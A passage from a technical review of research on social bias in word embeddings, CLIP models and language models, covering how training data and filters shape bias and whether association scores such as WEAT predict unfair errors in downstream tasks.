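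That last result may be noise. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models trained on the same data from different random starting points, the physical appearance scores varied by 19 percentage points, while the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by only four. A developer who trains one model with a source and one without it could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the source.

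### Tracing bias in large models

The shortcut that made influence functions fast for GloVe doesn't work for large language models. GloVe gives each word its own vector, which the method can update separately, but a large language model uses the same parameters for all words, so deleting a document can change how it handles any of them.

Instead of retraining a model, some researchers count how often words appear together in its training data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched the three-trillion-token training corpus of the open model OLMo for 220 occupations, sampling 100,000 documents for each. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female than with male words. The proportions in text generated by the model followed those in the corpus but were slightly more skewed. This supports the idea that the bias comes from the data, but Thaler and colleagues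 did not retrain the model, so they could not show which documents caused it.

Counts can also fail to explain a model's behaviour. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked a later version, OLMo 3, for stories about workers without specifying their gender. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times as high as before. Yet the fine-tuning data contained only 7.7 per cent more female than male words, and most of the 15 occupations studied appeared mainly in connection with men. A developer who filtered this data by counting would probably have expected the opposite shift.

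Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, came closest to repeating the full GloVe experiment with large models. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to predict people's occupations from 10,000 short biographies. They added another 150 biographies of female physicians, which they had deliberately labelled "nurse". To find these again, they collected 50 biased answers from the model and calculated a gradient for them, meaning the direction in which training on those answers would push the model's parameters. They compared it with the gradient for each training biography:

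influence = average learning rate × cos(gradient for the biased answers, gradient for the biography)

A biography ranks high if training on it pushes the model in the same direction as the biased answers do. The researchers deleted the top 100 and retrained. They then took biographies of physicians and measured how much more often the model recognised the men as physicians than the women:

| Training data | Gap in Llama-3-8B | Gap in Gemma-2-9B |
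|---|---|---|
| Without the mislabelled biographies | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| With the mislabelled biographies | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| After deleting 100 chosen by gradient | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| After deleting 100 chosen by embedding similarity | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The gradient method removed the added gap in Gemma but barely reduced it in Llama. It found 67 of the 150 planted biographies for Gemma and 61 for Llama, so most stayed in the data. The embedding method, which looked for texts similar to the biased examples, made the gap in Llama much worse even though half the biographies it deleted were mislabelled. Finding many bad documents therefore doesn't guarantee a fairer model. Pan and colleagues give no margins of error and did not delete random biographies for comparison, so small differences in the table may be noise.

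This experiment starts from unequal results in the task, so it needs no association test and avoids the question of whether the test's score predicts discrimination. But planted errors of a single kind are much easier to find than a stereotype spread across ordinary text.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested several tracing methods on a more realistic mixture, with fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. The target was toxic text rather than stereotypes. The methods became much less accurate when the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples. In some applications, ordinary classifiers matched or outperformed the tracing methods. A filter with the same weakness could delete articles that criticise a stereotype along with those that repeat it.

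The computation needed for retraining limits how far researchers can check such methods. Jiao and colleagues note that even approximate versions of the leave-one-out test need hundreds of retrainings, which is impractical for large models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its tracing by retraining. The first OLMo model was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, about 2,500 times as much text as the *Times* corpus.

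None of these studies traces a social bias to individual documents in a large model's original training data, deletes them and retrains the model. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, points out that developers still can't predict which changes to the data would produce the behaviour they want. They have to make a change, train a model and measure the result.

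## Comparisons across many datasets and models

The largest studies compare existing corpora and models because retraining a large model is expensive. They can cover a century of text or more than a hundred models. But existing datasets differ in size, source, language and filtering at once, so a difference in their scores usually has more than one possible cause.

### Do the scores track society?

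Caliskan and colleagues showed that a single embedding can rank occupations by their share of women. To compare corpora, a developer also needs a score to mean the same thing in each one. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues checked this in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), using nine embeddings, one for each decade of American English from 1910 to 1990. Their score measures how much closer an occupation's vector is to the average vector for female words than to the average for male words.

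In every decade, the scores correlated with women's share of each occupation. One regression line for all the decades explained 23.6 per cent of the variation, and allowing a separate adjustment for each decade raised this only to 29.8 per cent. A given score therefore corresponded to roughly the same share of women whichever decade the text came from.

The scores also contained stereotypes that employment figures don't explain. In each decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the male words. For a modern embedding trained on Google News, Garg and colleagues calculated how far each occupation's score departed from what women's share of the job would predict, then did the same for people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was. The two sets of departures correlated at 0.81. A high score can therefore reflect who does a job, what people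 believe about it, or both, and a developer needs outside data to tell which.

Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, compared countries instead of decades. They took career and family IAT results from 657,335 people in 39 countries and calculated a WEAT-style score for each country's main language, using Wikipedia and film and television subtitles. The main correlations from both studies are below (for Garg and colleagues, they are square roots of the published r² values):

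| Study | Association score | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Gender and occupation, Google News | Women's share of each occupation | 0.71 |
| Garg and colleagues | Gender and occupation, each decade | Women's share in that decade | 0.35 or more |
| Garg and colleagues | Hispanic surnames and occupation, Google News | Hispanic share of each occupation | 0.53 |
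| Garg and colleagues | Asian surnames and occupation, Google News | Asian share of each occupation | 0.25 |
| Lewis and Lupyan | Gender and career, Wikipedia | National IAT results | 0.48 |
| Lewis and Lupyan | Gender and career, subtitles | National IAT results | 0.50 |
| Lewis and Lupyan | Gender and career, subtitles | Women's share of science and technology graduates | −0.55 |
| Lewis and Lupyan | Gender and career, Wikipedia | Women's share of science and technology graduates | −0.19 (not significant) |

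This is the best evidence that association scores measure a real property of a corpus. The evidence is stronger for gender than for ethnicity, and Garg and colleagues could not extend their method to Black Americans because many Black and White Americans share surnames. The correlation of 0.48 is based on only 25 languages, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.74, so a small difference between two corpora is weak evidence of a difference between the societies that produced them.

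The correlations don't show whether language shapes people's stereotypes. Lewis and Lupyan point out that language may reflect what people already think, or that something else may influence both. One such influence could be the age of a country's population, since countries with older populations had stronger associations on the IAT (a correlation of 0.61), even after adjustment for test-takers' ages. To separate these explanations, the researchers suggest following languages over time, testing bilingual people in both of their languages, or experimentally changing the word patterns people encounter.

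*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied the WEAT to Wikipedia corpora in 82 languages and to corpora in 75 languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found the pattern described in its title. A developer who kept only the languages with the lowest scores would therefore tend to choose text from poorer countries, where women are not necessarily closer to equality with men.

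### Testing 131 CLIP models

The largest comparison of association scores covers CLIP models, which match images with captions. OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion use it as a component. A CLIP model has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers it between the image and the other captions in the batch.

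A trained model can then sort pictures into categories it was never specifically taught. The user writes a caption for each category, and the model picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity to the picture. If a photograph of a woman in a white coat has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a doctor" and 0.28 with "a photo of a nurse", the model labels her a nurse. Because cosine similarity determines the label, an association can directly change the output.

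In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models, which had between 102 million and 5 billion parameters and were trained on 26 datasets. They adapted the SEAT and iEAT to compare flowers with insects, musical instruments with weapons, White with Black Americans, women with men, and young with old people. Each test measured which of the two lay closer to pleasant words or pictures. Some tests used only text, some used only images, and some paired images with words. Running 26 tests on each model produced 3,406 scores.

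A positive score matched the association usually found in people, including a more pleasant association for women than for men. About 79 per cent of the scores were positive. The average d was 1.34 for flowers and insects and 1.49 for instruments and weapons, but only 0.36 for gender, 0.25 for race and 0.01 for age. The age average combines opposite results, since young people came out as more pleasant in text and older people in images.

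The researchers chose the pleasant and unpleasant items from lists that people had rated, which made the scores slightly less variable. But some of the items still refer to social groups. The pleasant words include "brotherhood", and the unpleasant pictures include two of Ku Klux Klan rallies. These items could affect the gender and race tests for reasons other than prejudice in the model.

### What the regression found

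To separate the possible influences on the scores, Ghate and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression. In simplified form:

d = β₀ + β₁ log(parameters) + β₂ (architecture) + β₃ (dataset) + β₄ log(dataset size) + adjustments for the type of test + error

Each dataset's coefficient is the predicted difference in d between a model trained on that dataset and one trained on CC12M, a dataset of 12 million image-caption pairs, if everything else in the equation stays the same. For example, a model with an average score of 0.30 after training on CC12M would have a predicted average of about 0.91 after training on DFN data. DFN stands for "data filtering network", a neural network trained to pick out high-quality pairs.

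| Family of training data | How developers selected it | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | Learned quality filter | 0.608 (0.380 to 0.835) |
| CommonPool | Web crawl, with some filtered versions | 0.399 (0.191 to 0.608) |
| DataComp | Filtered selection from CommonPool | 0.360 (0.149 to 0.571) |
| LAION | Web crawl filtered with CLIP | 0.333 (0.125 to 0.541) |
| MetaCLIP | Web crawl balanced across a list of concepts | 0.314 (0.096 to 0.532) |
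| YFCC15M | Flickr photographs with titles or descriptions | 0.233 (0.025 to 0.441) |

Three other families, including OpenAI's original data, had coefficients between 0.35 and 0.40. The number of parameters made almost no difference (0.010). Neither architecture nor dataset size was significant at the researchers' strict threshold of p < 0.01, but dataset size (p = 0.037) and one family of architectures (p = 0.041) would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A much smaller audit, *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), compared four multilingual CLIP models in ten languages and concluded that architecture, grammatical gender and the amount of text available in each language all affected bias.

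Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for quality amplifies bias. The evidence that the choice of dataset affects bias is good, but the evidence about filtering is weaker. The regression compares each dataset family with CC12M. It doesn't test whether DFN differs from the other families, and their intervals overlap with DFN's. DataComp, which was filtered from CommonPool, scored about the same as the CommonPool family. The regression also has no term for the individual model, even though the 26 scores from each model are not independent, so the true intervals are probably wider.

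The coefficients also combine harmless associations with social ones. Eight of the 26 tests concern only flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. These tests could account for part of the DFN result, but not all of it, because their average d would have had to rise by about 2, from roughly zero to the maximum. The gender tests could also account for part of it, and there a higher score means that the model associates women more strongly with pleasantness. The coefficient of 0.608 therefore doesn't measure how much more prejudiced DFN models are.

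CC12M may have scored low because its developers replaced people's names in the captions with a "person" token, which removes some of the signals that link names with social groups. Ghate and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced bias, but they did not test it. CC12M is also one of the smallest datasets, and YFCC15M, which is about the same size, had the next lowest coefficient, so models trained on little data may have weaker associations of every kind. Training the same model on CC12M with and without the names would show which explanation is right.

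Comparing whole datasets can't show which of their contents affect a model's bias. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in the images of one of these datasets, then counted how often each gender appeared with particular categories in the captions. A linear fit to these counts predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the data.

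This is better evidence that the data affects the model than a difference between dataset families is, because it links particular associations in the model to particular patterns in the images and captions. But it doesn't show that changing the counts would change the model by the predicted amount. The ethnicity labels are also uncertain, since even two human annotators agreed only moderately on them.

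### Higher scores and better models

"Downstream performance" in Ghate and colleagues' title means accuracy on VTAB+, a set of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. It does not mean fairness. The correlations between accuracy and association scores were:

| Test | Correlation with accuracy on image tasks |
|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| Instruments and weapons | 0.71 to 0.82 |
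| Race, images only | 0.35 |
| Gender, text only | −0.27 |
| Gender, images of people with pleasant and unpleasant words | −0.51 |

Most of the other race and age correlations were not significant. The first two rows are unsurprising, because a model that recognises flowers and weapons well should also separate them cleanly from insects and instruments. For race, more accurate models associated White people somewhat more strongly with pleasant images, but only when the test used images alone. For gender, a positive score favours women, so the negative correlations mean that the association with pleasantness shifted towards men in more accurate models. It would be misleading to call this shift "less bias".

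A developer who rejected high-scoring models would therefore often reject the more accurate ones, as with the small language models that Trhlik and colleagues trained.

The DFN models did well on at least one measure of unequal errors. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested whether 194 models could identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond celebrities are men, so a model that uses gender as a shortcut tends to get blond men wrong. The researchers recorded each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst. Models trained on DFN-5B averaged 86.2 per cent, the highest average for any training dataset.

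The data family with the highest association scores thus produced the models with the best results for the worst-off group, and a filter based on those scores would have rejected these models. This doesn't prove that association scores are useless, because hair colour has little to do with pleasantness and the two studies tested different sets of models.

Sarridis and colleagues also show that comparing models without matching them can mislead. Across all their models, those with more parameters tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs (a correlation of 0.48), probably because larger models often have other advantages, such as more or better training data. The researchers also compared models within 11 sets that differed in size but had the same model family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which a model divides an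 image). There, larger models were on average 0.56 percentage points worse. Matching of this kind is the nearest that a comparison of existing models can come to an experiment, although it can't control for differences that nobody recorded.

Even a real difference between CLIP models may not persist after further training. Developers often connect a CLIP model to a language model and train the combination for a new task. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that the resulting representations converge whichever CLIP model is used, which weakens any effect of the CLIP model's original bias on the finished system.

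### Whom the filters remove

Developers already filter nearly all web data for quality or offensive content, and these filters change how often different groups appear. One common method uses CLIP to calculate the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, then discards pairs below a threshold. Association tests also use cosine similarity, and any stereotype in CLIP can affect which pairs are kept.

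In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and kept the top 30 per cent, as DataComp's developers had done. Captions containing "career" or "technology" passed more often when they mentioned men than when they mentioned women, while those containing "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned women. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed less often than those naming other identities, and text in most non-Western languages passed less often than text in English.

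The filter also widened an existing gender gap. In a sample of single-face images, software identified 42.1 per cent more male than female faces before filtering and 63.9 per cent more afterwards. The filter particularly disadvantaged older women. But images that the researchers' method grouped as White passed less often than those grouped as Black, even though White people were the majority.

These results suggest that quality filtering could strengthen stereotypes by preferentially keeping pairs that fit them. Hong and colleagues did not train models on the filtered data, so they could not check whether this happens. A direct test would be to train identical models on the filtered data and on a random sample of the unfiltered data of the same size. Hong and colleagues also note that some groups' images may come from websites with better captions, in which case even an unbiased filter would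 remove the groups' images at different rates.

Blocklists are simpler and can do more damage. The developers of C4, a large corpus of English web text, removed every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that only 31 per cent of a sample of the removed pages fell into largely sexual categories, and that others dealt with medicine, science or law.

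They also used a statistical model of dialect to estimate which varieties of English the blocklist affected. It removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. The blocklist was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned ethnicity. The researchers read a small sample of the removed pages and found that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive, including pages about same-sex marriage.

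More recent filters have similar problems. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared strategies for removing harmful text and found that both word-based rules and trained classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Quality filters seemed to affect men more, but did not necessarily remove harmful content.

A filter can reduce the share of abusive text about a group while removing most of the text about that group. Suppose 1,000 documents mention a minority and 300 of them are abusive. A filter that removes 270 of the abusive documents and 280 of the others cuts the abusive share from 30 per cent to under 7 per cent, but also discards 55 per cent of the documents about the group. The score on an association test might still improve, because the test compares the directions of word vectors and does not measure how much text remains. Dodge and colleagues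 warn that models trained on such data will work less well on text by and about the excluded groups. A developer can easily check for this by counting how many documents about each group, and in each dialect, pass the filter.

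## Experiments linking association scores to errors in language tasks

Lowering an association score makes a system fairer only if the system then makes fewer unfair errors. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by changing the associations in a model and measuring the effect on a language task. The early results conflict, and most come from word embeddings or from language models much smaller than those in use today.

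### Equal recall and equal precision

Recall is the share of the cases a system should accept that it does accept. Precision is the share of the cases it accepts that it was right to accept. Equality of opportunity requires equal recall for two groups, and predictive parity requires equal precision. If Y = 1 marks a case that deserves acceptance, Ŷ = 1 marks a case that the system accepts, and A is the group, the two conditions are:

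Equality of opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = women)

Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = men) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = women)

Suppose a tool picks applicants to invite for interview:

| | Men | Women, same pass mark | Women, lower pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Applicants invited | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Qualified applicants invited | 80 | 24 | 40 |
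| Recall | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

With the same pass mark for everyone, an invited woman is as likely to be qualified as an invited man, so predictive parity holds, but the tool rejects more than half of the qualified women. A lower pass mark for women gives equality of opportunity but breaks predictive parity. F1 combines precision and recall (twice their product, divided by their sum), so it may not show which of the two differs between women and men.

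Which error is more harmful depends on the task. A hate speech detector with low precision for one group's posts censors harmless writing, and one with low recall for abuse aimed at a group leaves much of that abuse online.

### Making embeddings more and less biased

In 2020, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues ran the first systematic test of the link between association scores and errors in language tasks. They had counted 34 recent conference papers that used the WEAT or its sentence version, but knew of no research that had checked whether a better score leads to a fairer application.

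The researchers trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, then strengthened or weakened the gender associations to produce many embeddings with different levels of bias. One method deleted sentences from the training text, never more than 5 per cent of it. Deleting sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one about a woman who is a housekeeper, lowered the bias, and deleting sentences that contradict a stereotype raised it. The other method, Attract-Repel, adjusted finished embeddings by pulling chosen pairs of words together and pushing others apart. They avoided the projection method of Bolukbasi and colleagues because it leaves a word's neighbours in place.

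For each embedding, the researchers calculated the WEAT effect size, trained a system for a task on top of the embedding with the vectors fixed, and measured the gaps in precision and recall. One task was coreference, working out whom a pronoun refers to. They tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". Half the sentences fit occupational stereotypes and half contradict them, and a fair system does equally well on both. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For English, the researchers labelled 10,000 tweets as targeting men, women or neither.

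Across hundreds of trained models, they found no correlation that held throughout:

| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference in English, gender | Moderate positive correlation for precision and recall | None |
| Hate speech in English, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Hate speech in Spanish, gender | None | Moderate negative correlation for precision |
| Hate speech in Spanish, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall, but only after changes to the text |

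Coreference gave the clearest result, as the researchers had expected, because the task and the association tests both concern gender and work. They suggest that fastText gave less predictable results because it builds a word's vector partly from vectors for fragments of the word. Its vector for "childish" includes one for "child", so changing one word's vector also changes those of words that share its fragments.

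In English hate speech detection, a lower WEAT score went with a smaller gap in recall when the researchers adjusted finished vectors, but with a larger gap when they changed the training text. Taken together, the results show no correlation. A developer who knows only that the score fell therefore can't tell whether the gap shrank or grew.

The direction of the gender gap in precision also depended on the embedding. Before any changes, the fastText system's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, while the word2vec system's was 4 points lower for hate speech against men. The Spanish results come from fewer embeddings, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think the positive correlation for migrants is probably noise.

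### Mismatched words

The WEAT lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used cover careers, maths and science, while WinoBias covers specific jobs such as physician and secretary, so a null result might mean only that the two measures covered different stereotypes. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) tested this by taking the WEAT words from each task's own data. For WinoBias, these were its stereotypically male and female jobs and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, Katô and Miyao picked words that were unusually common in hateful tweets or in tweets about one group.

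They made 45 embeddings with different levels of bias and calculated rank correlations between the WEAT scores and the gaps in precision, recall and F1:

| Task | WEAT with words from the task | WEAT with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference on WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, tweets about men and about women | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, White-sounding and African American-sounding tweets | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

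For coreference, the correlation went from almost none to very strong when the words were matched. This happened with both kinds of embedding, so fastText's use of word fragments can't be the main reason for the earlier null result.

The two columns differ both in the words tested and in the words Katô and Miyao used to change the embeddings. For the first column, they moved "physician" and "secretary" relative to "he" and "she". For the second, they moved the words on the WEAT lists and their close neighbours. The experiment therefore shows that changing the link between a job and a pronoun changes how a coreference system treats that pair. The second column suggests that debiasing one set of words does not help people whose jobs are not on the list.

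Even at a perfect WEAT score of zero, the F1 gap on WinoBias was about 0.1, so a filter that required a score of zero would approve a system that does clearly worse on sentences that contradict stereotypes.

The hate speech results are harder to interpret. If an embedding links African American-sounding words more closely with hateful ones, a detector that uses it should flag more tweets containing those words. It would catch more hateful tweets, which raises recall for that group, but also flag more harmless ones, which lowers precision. The precision and recall gaps should then move in opposite directions, and F1 should barely change. With matched words, all eight WEAT correlations for precision and recall had the expected sign, but only one was significant (0.33, for gender and recall in word2vec). Because the eight results share data, their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent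 results would be, though it is more consistent with a small effect than with none.

Katô and Miyao say the tasks differ because a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hateful. A coreference system has to link a pronoun to a job, which is close to what the WEAT measures. A hate speech detector classifies the whole tweet, so the vectors of a few words have less influence on the result.

Matching also helped in contextual language models, but less consistently. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For each measure they calculated how much the scores varied between groups, and then checked whether models with more variation on one measure also had more on another. One of the association scores was CEAT, which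 draws its contexts from Reddit. They first ran it with pleasant and unpleasant words, and then with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words that they chose from a dataset of online comments:

| Correlation of CEAT with | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in toxicity detection | −0.12, then 0.04 | −0.06, then 0.08 | 0.28, then 0.42 |
| False alarms in hate speech detection | −0.12, then 0.17 | −0.05, then 0.49 | 0.23, then 0.43 |
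| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21, then 0.91 | 0.41, then 0.41 | 0.19, then 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03, then −0.46 | 0.67, then −0.18 | −0.42, then 0.38 |

Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity rose and the ninth stayed the same. The original words matched sentiment better, and two of its three correlations fell. This pattern supports the explanation that mismatched words weakened the correlations. But the toxic words came from the same comments that the researchers used to test toxicity detection, and the correlations for gender and race on that test stayed close to zero, so mismatched words can't fully explain those two results.

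Association scores depend on the text in which researchers measure them as well as on the words. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) use "compression" as the association score, which measures how easily a second model can extract a person's gender from the first model's internal representations. They studied RoBERTa models that had learned to predict occupations from short biographies. Some had trained on the original biographies, some on a version with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and some on a version without words such as "he" and "she".

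Orgad and Belinkov found that compression measured on the biographies explained 57 per cent of the variation in one measure of unfairness in the task (r² = 0.567). Compression measured in the same models on WinoBias sentences explained 2.5 per cent of that variation (r² = 0.025). A developer who measured compression only on the WinoBias sentences would therefore have learned almost nothing about how fairly the models treated the biographies.

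The first of these results comes from *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), which found that compression correlated with many measures of unfairness in tasks and was much more reliable than CEAT. Compression could help a developer who has text from the task and knows the gender of the people in it, but lacks the correct answers needed to count errors. The correlation doesn't show that lowering compression makes a model fairer, because the changes to the training data could have affected compression and errors separately.

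### Fine-tuning and the task's own data

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed while they trained the task systems. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes the whole model, so it could undo the effects of earlier debiasing. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility with RoBERTa in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that a pre-trained model's stereotypes carry over into unfair behaviour after fine-tuning.

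Their first task was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography. They removed the pronouns from more than 400,000 biographies, then compared recall for people whose biographies had used "she" with recall for those whose biographies had used "he". The second task was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and they measured how often the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention a group. The association scores came from the model's word predictions. For occupations, the scores measured how much more likely the model was to predict "she" than "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". For comments, the scores measured how negative the model's predicted words were after a mention of a group.

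They changed either the model before fine-tuning or the fine-tuning data, and correlated the occupations' or groups' gaps with those from the unchanged system:

| Change | Task | Correlation with the original gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights instead of a pre-trained model | Biographies | 0.93 |
| Random weights instead of a pre-trained model | Comments | 0.64 |
| Debiasing the embeddings at 50 times the standard strength | Biographies | 0.96 |
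| Equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation | Biographies | 0.94 |
| Deleting every fine-tuning comment that mentions a listed group | Comments | 0.93 |

Debiasing lowered the association scores as intended but hardly affected the biography task. The model still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies had used "he". This ratio would have fallen if debiasing had shrunk every gap by the same proportion, a change that a correlation could miss.

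The models with random weights had no associations from pre-training, yet they learned nearly the same gaps between occupations from the biographies. They were less accurate (80.4 per cent, compared with 86.3), but their gaps must have come from the fine-tuning data. This holds even if the debiasing treatment was too superficial to affect the task, as it may have been, since Gonen and Goldberg found that debiasing a few directions in an embedding leaves much of the gender information behind.

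Steed and colleagues then estimated how much each stage contributes, with a regression that in simplified form is:

log(recall for "she" ÷ recall for "he") = β₀ + β₁ (association score) + β₂ (share of "she" biographies) + adjustments for the model and the test sentence

Each observation concerns one occupation. The recall ratio was 6.5 per cent higher when an occupation had 10 per cent more "she" biographies. It was only 0.5 per cent higher when the association score was lower by as much as debiasing had lowered it for nurses. In the comments, both stages had a noticeable effect. False alarms rose 3.7 per cent with a rise of one standard deviation in negative associations, and 6.3 per cent with a 10 per cent rise in toxic mentions of the group.

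Before any changes, the association scores correlated with the gaps, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across the groups in the comments. The web pages used to pretrain RoBERTa and the biographies used to fine-tune it contain many of the same stereotypes, so the scores can correlate with the gaps even though the gaps come mainly from the fine-tuning data.

Balancing the fine-tuning data may not be enough. Using equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies made almost no difference, so the share of "she" biographies probably stands in for something else, such as differences in how people describe male and female surgeons. Pre-training did matter in the comment task. RoBERTa labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and a pre-trained model still treated comments with such words unfairly after fine-tuning on data with no mentions of those words. Deleting the mentions removed the original pattern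 only in models without pre-training, where the correlation with the original gaps fell to 0.09.

An earlier experiment appears to directly contradict this. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that debiasing at an early stage can survive later fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech, penalising it whenever removing a word such as "Muslim" or "black" greatly changed its prediction. They then discarded the model's final layer and fine-tuned the rest on another set of posts, with no further debiasing.

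The table shows how unequal false alarm rates were between groups, using a test set of 77,000 artificial sentences about them. The researchers added up the differences between each group's false alarm rate and the overall rate, so a lower number is fairer. Gab is a social network, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

| First and second sets of posts | No first stage | First stage without debiasing | First stage with debiasing | Debiasing in the final stage |
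|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, then other posts from Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Early debiasing clearly carried over when both sets of posts came from Gab. When the sets came from different sites, much of the improvement came from the extra training stage, and the further benefit of debiasing was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Debiasing in the final stage worked best in all three cases.

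Transferring the effect to a different task was even harder. Jin and colleagues debiased a model for predicting occupations from biographies, fine-tuned it for coreference and tested it on WinoBias. The F1 gap was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 for the same two stages without debiasing. A model fine-tuned for coreference alone had a gap of 8.0, so debiasing offset only part of the increase from training on biographies.

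Steed and colleagues altered a general model's embeddings before it had learned any task, while Jin and colleagues trained a model not to rely on group words when classifying text, then gave it similar tasks. Jin and colleagues' method targets the error itself. Their result is evidence that a fairer model for one task can be a good starting point for a model for another, but they did not try to lower an association score, so their success can't be credited to lowering one.

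### Noisy measures

Correlations can also fail because the measures of unfairness are unreliable. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete five prompts 100 times each and used a classifier to count negative completions. The share rose from 4.6 to 15.6 per cent when they raised the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1, which makes the model's choice of words more random. Two researchers using different temperatures could report different levels of negativity for the same model.

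The comparisons with generated text also used a small sample of 12 models, because the other seven of the 19 were unsuitable for generating text. With 12 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a real but moderate link could easily go unnoticed.

Even a gap measured with little statistical error can depend on who is in the test set, especially if it is a gap in precision. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of nurses and mistakes 1 per cent of other people for nurses, whatever their gender. Its test set contains 900 female nurses, 100 male nurses, and 10,000 women and 10,000 men in other jobs. Among the women it labels as nurses, 810 are nurses and 100 are not, so precision is 0.89. Among the men, 90 are nurses and 100 are not, so precision is 0.47. The classifier has the same error rates for both genders, so the gap comes entirely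 from the test set. If the test set had 100 nurses of each gender, precision would be 0.47 for both.

Orgad and Belinkov found a similar effect in real data. They tested one model on the original biographies and on versions with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. On the original set, the gap in precision favoured women more in occupations where women were more common in the training data (a correlation of 0.71). On the balanced sets, the correlation was negative, at −0.80 when they repeated some biographies and −0.89 when they removed some. The correlation for recall stayed between 0.75 and 0.78. If a study compares association scores only with precision gaps on an unbalanced test set, any correlation it finds may therefore reflect the make-up of that set.

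Steed and colleagues found that recall gaps before and after debiasing correlated at 0.96, which could not have happened if the gaps had been mostly noise. The measured unfairness stayed much the same after debiasing, while the association score fell.

### The people a text mentions and the people who write it

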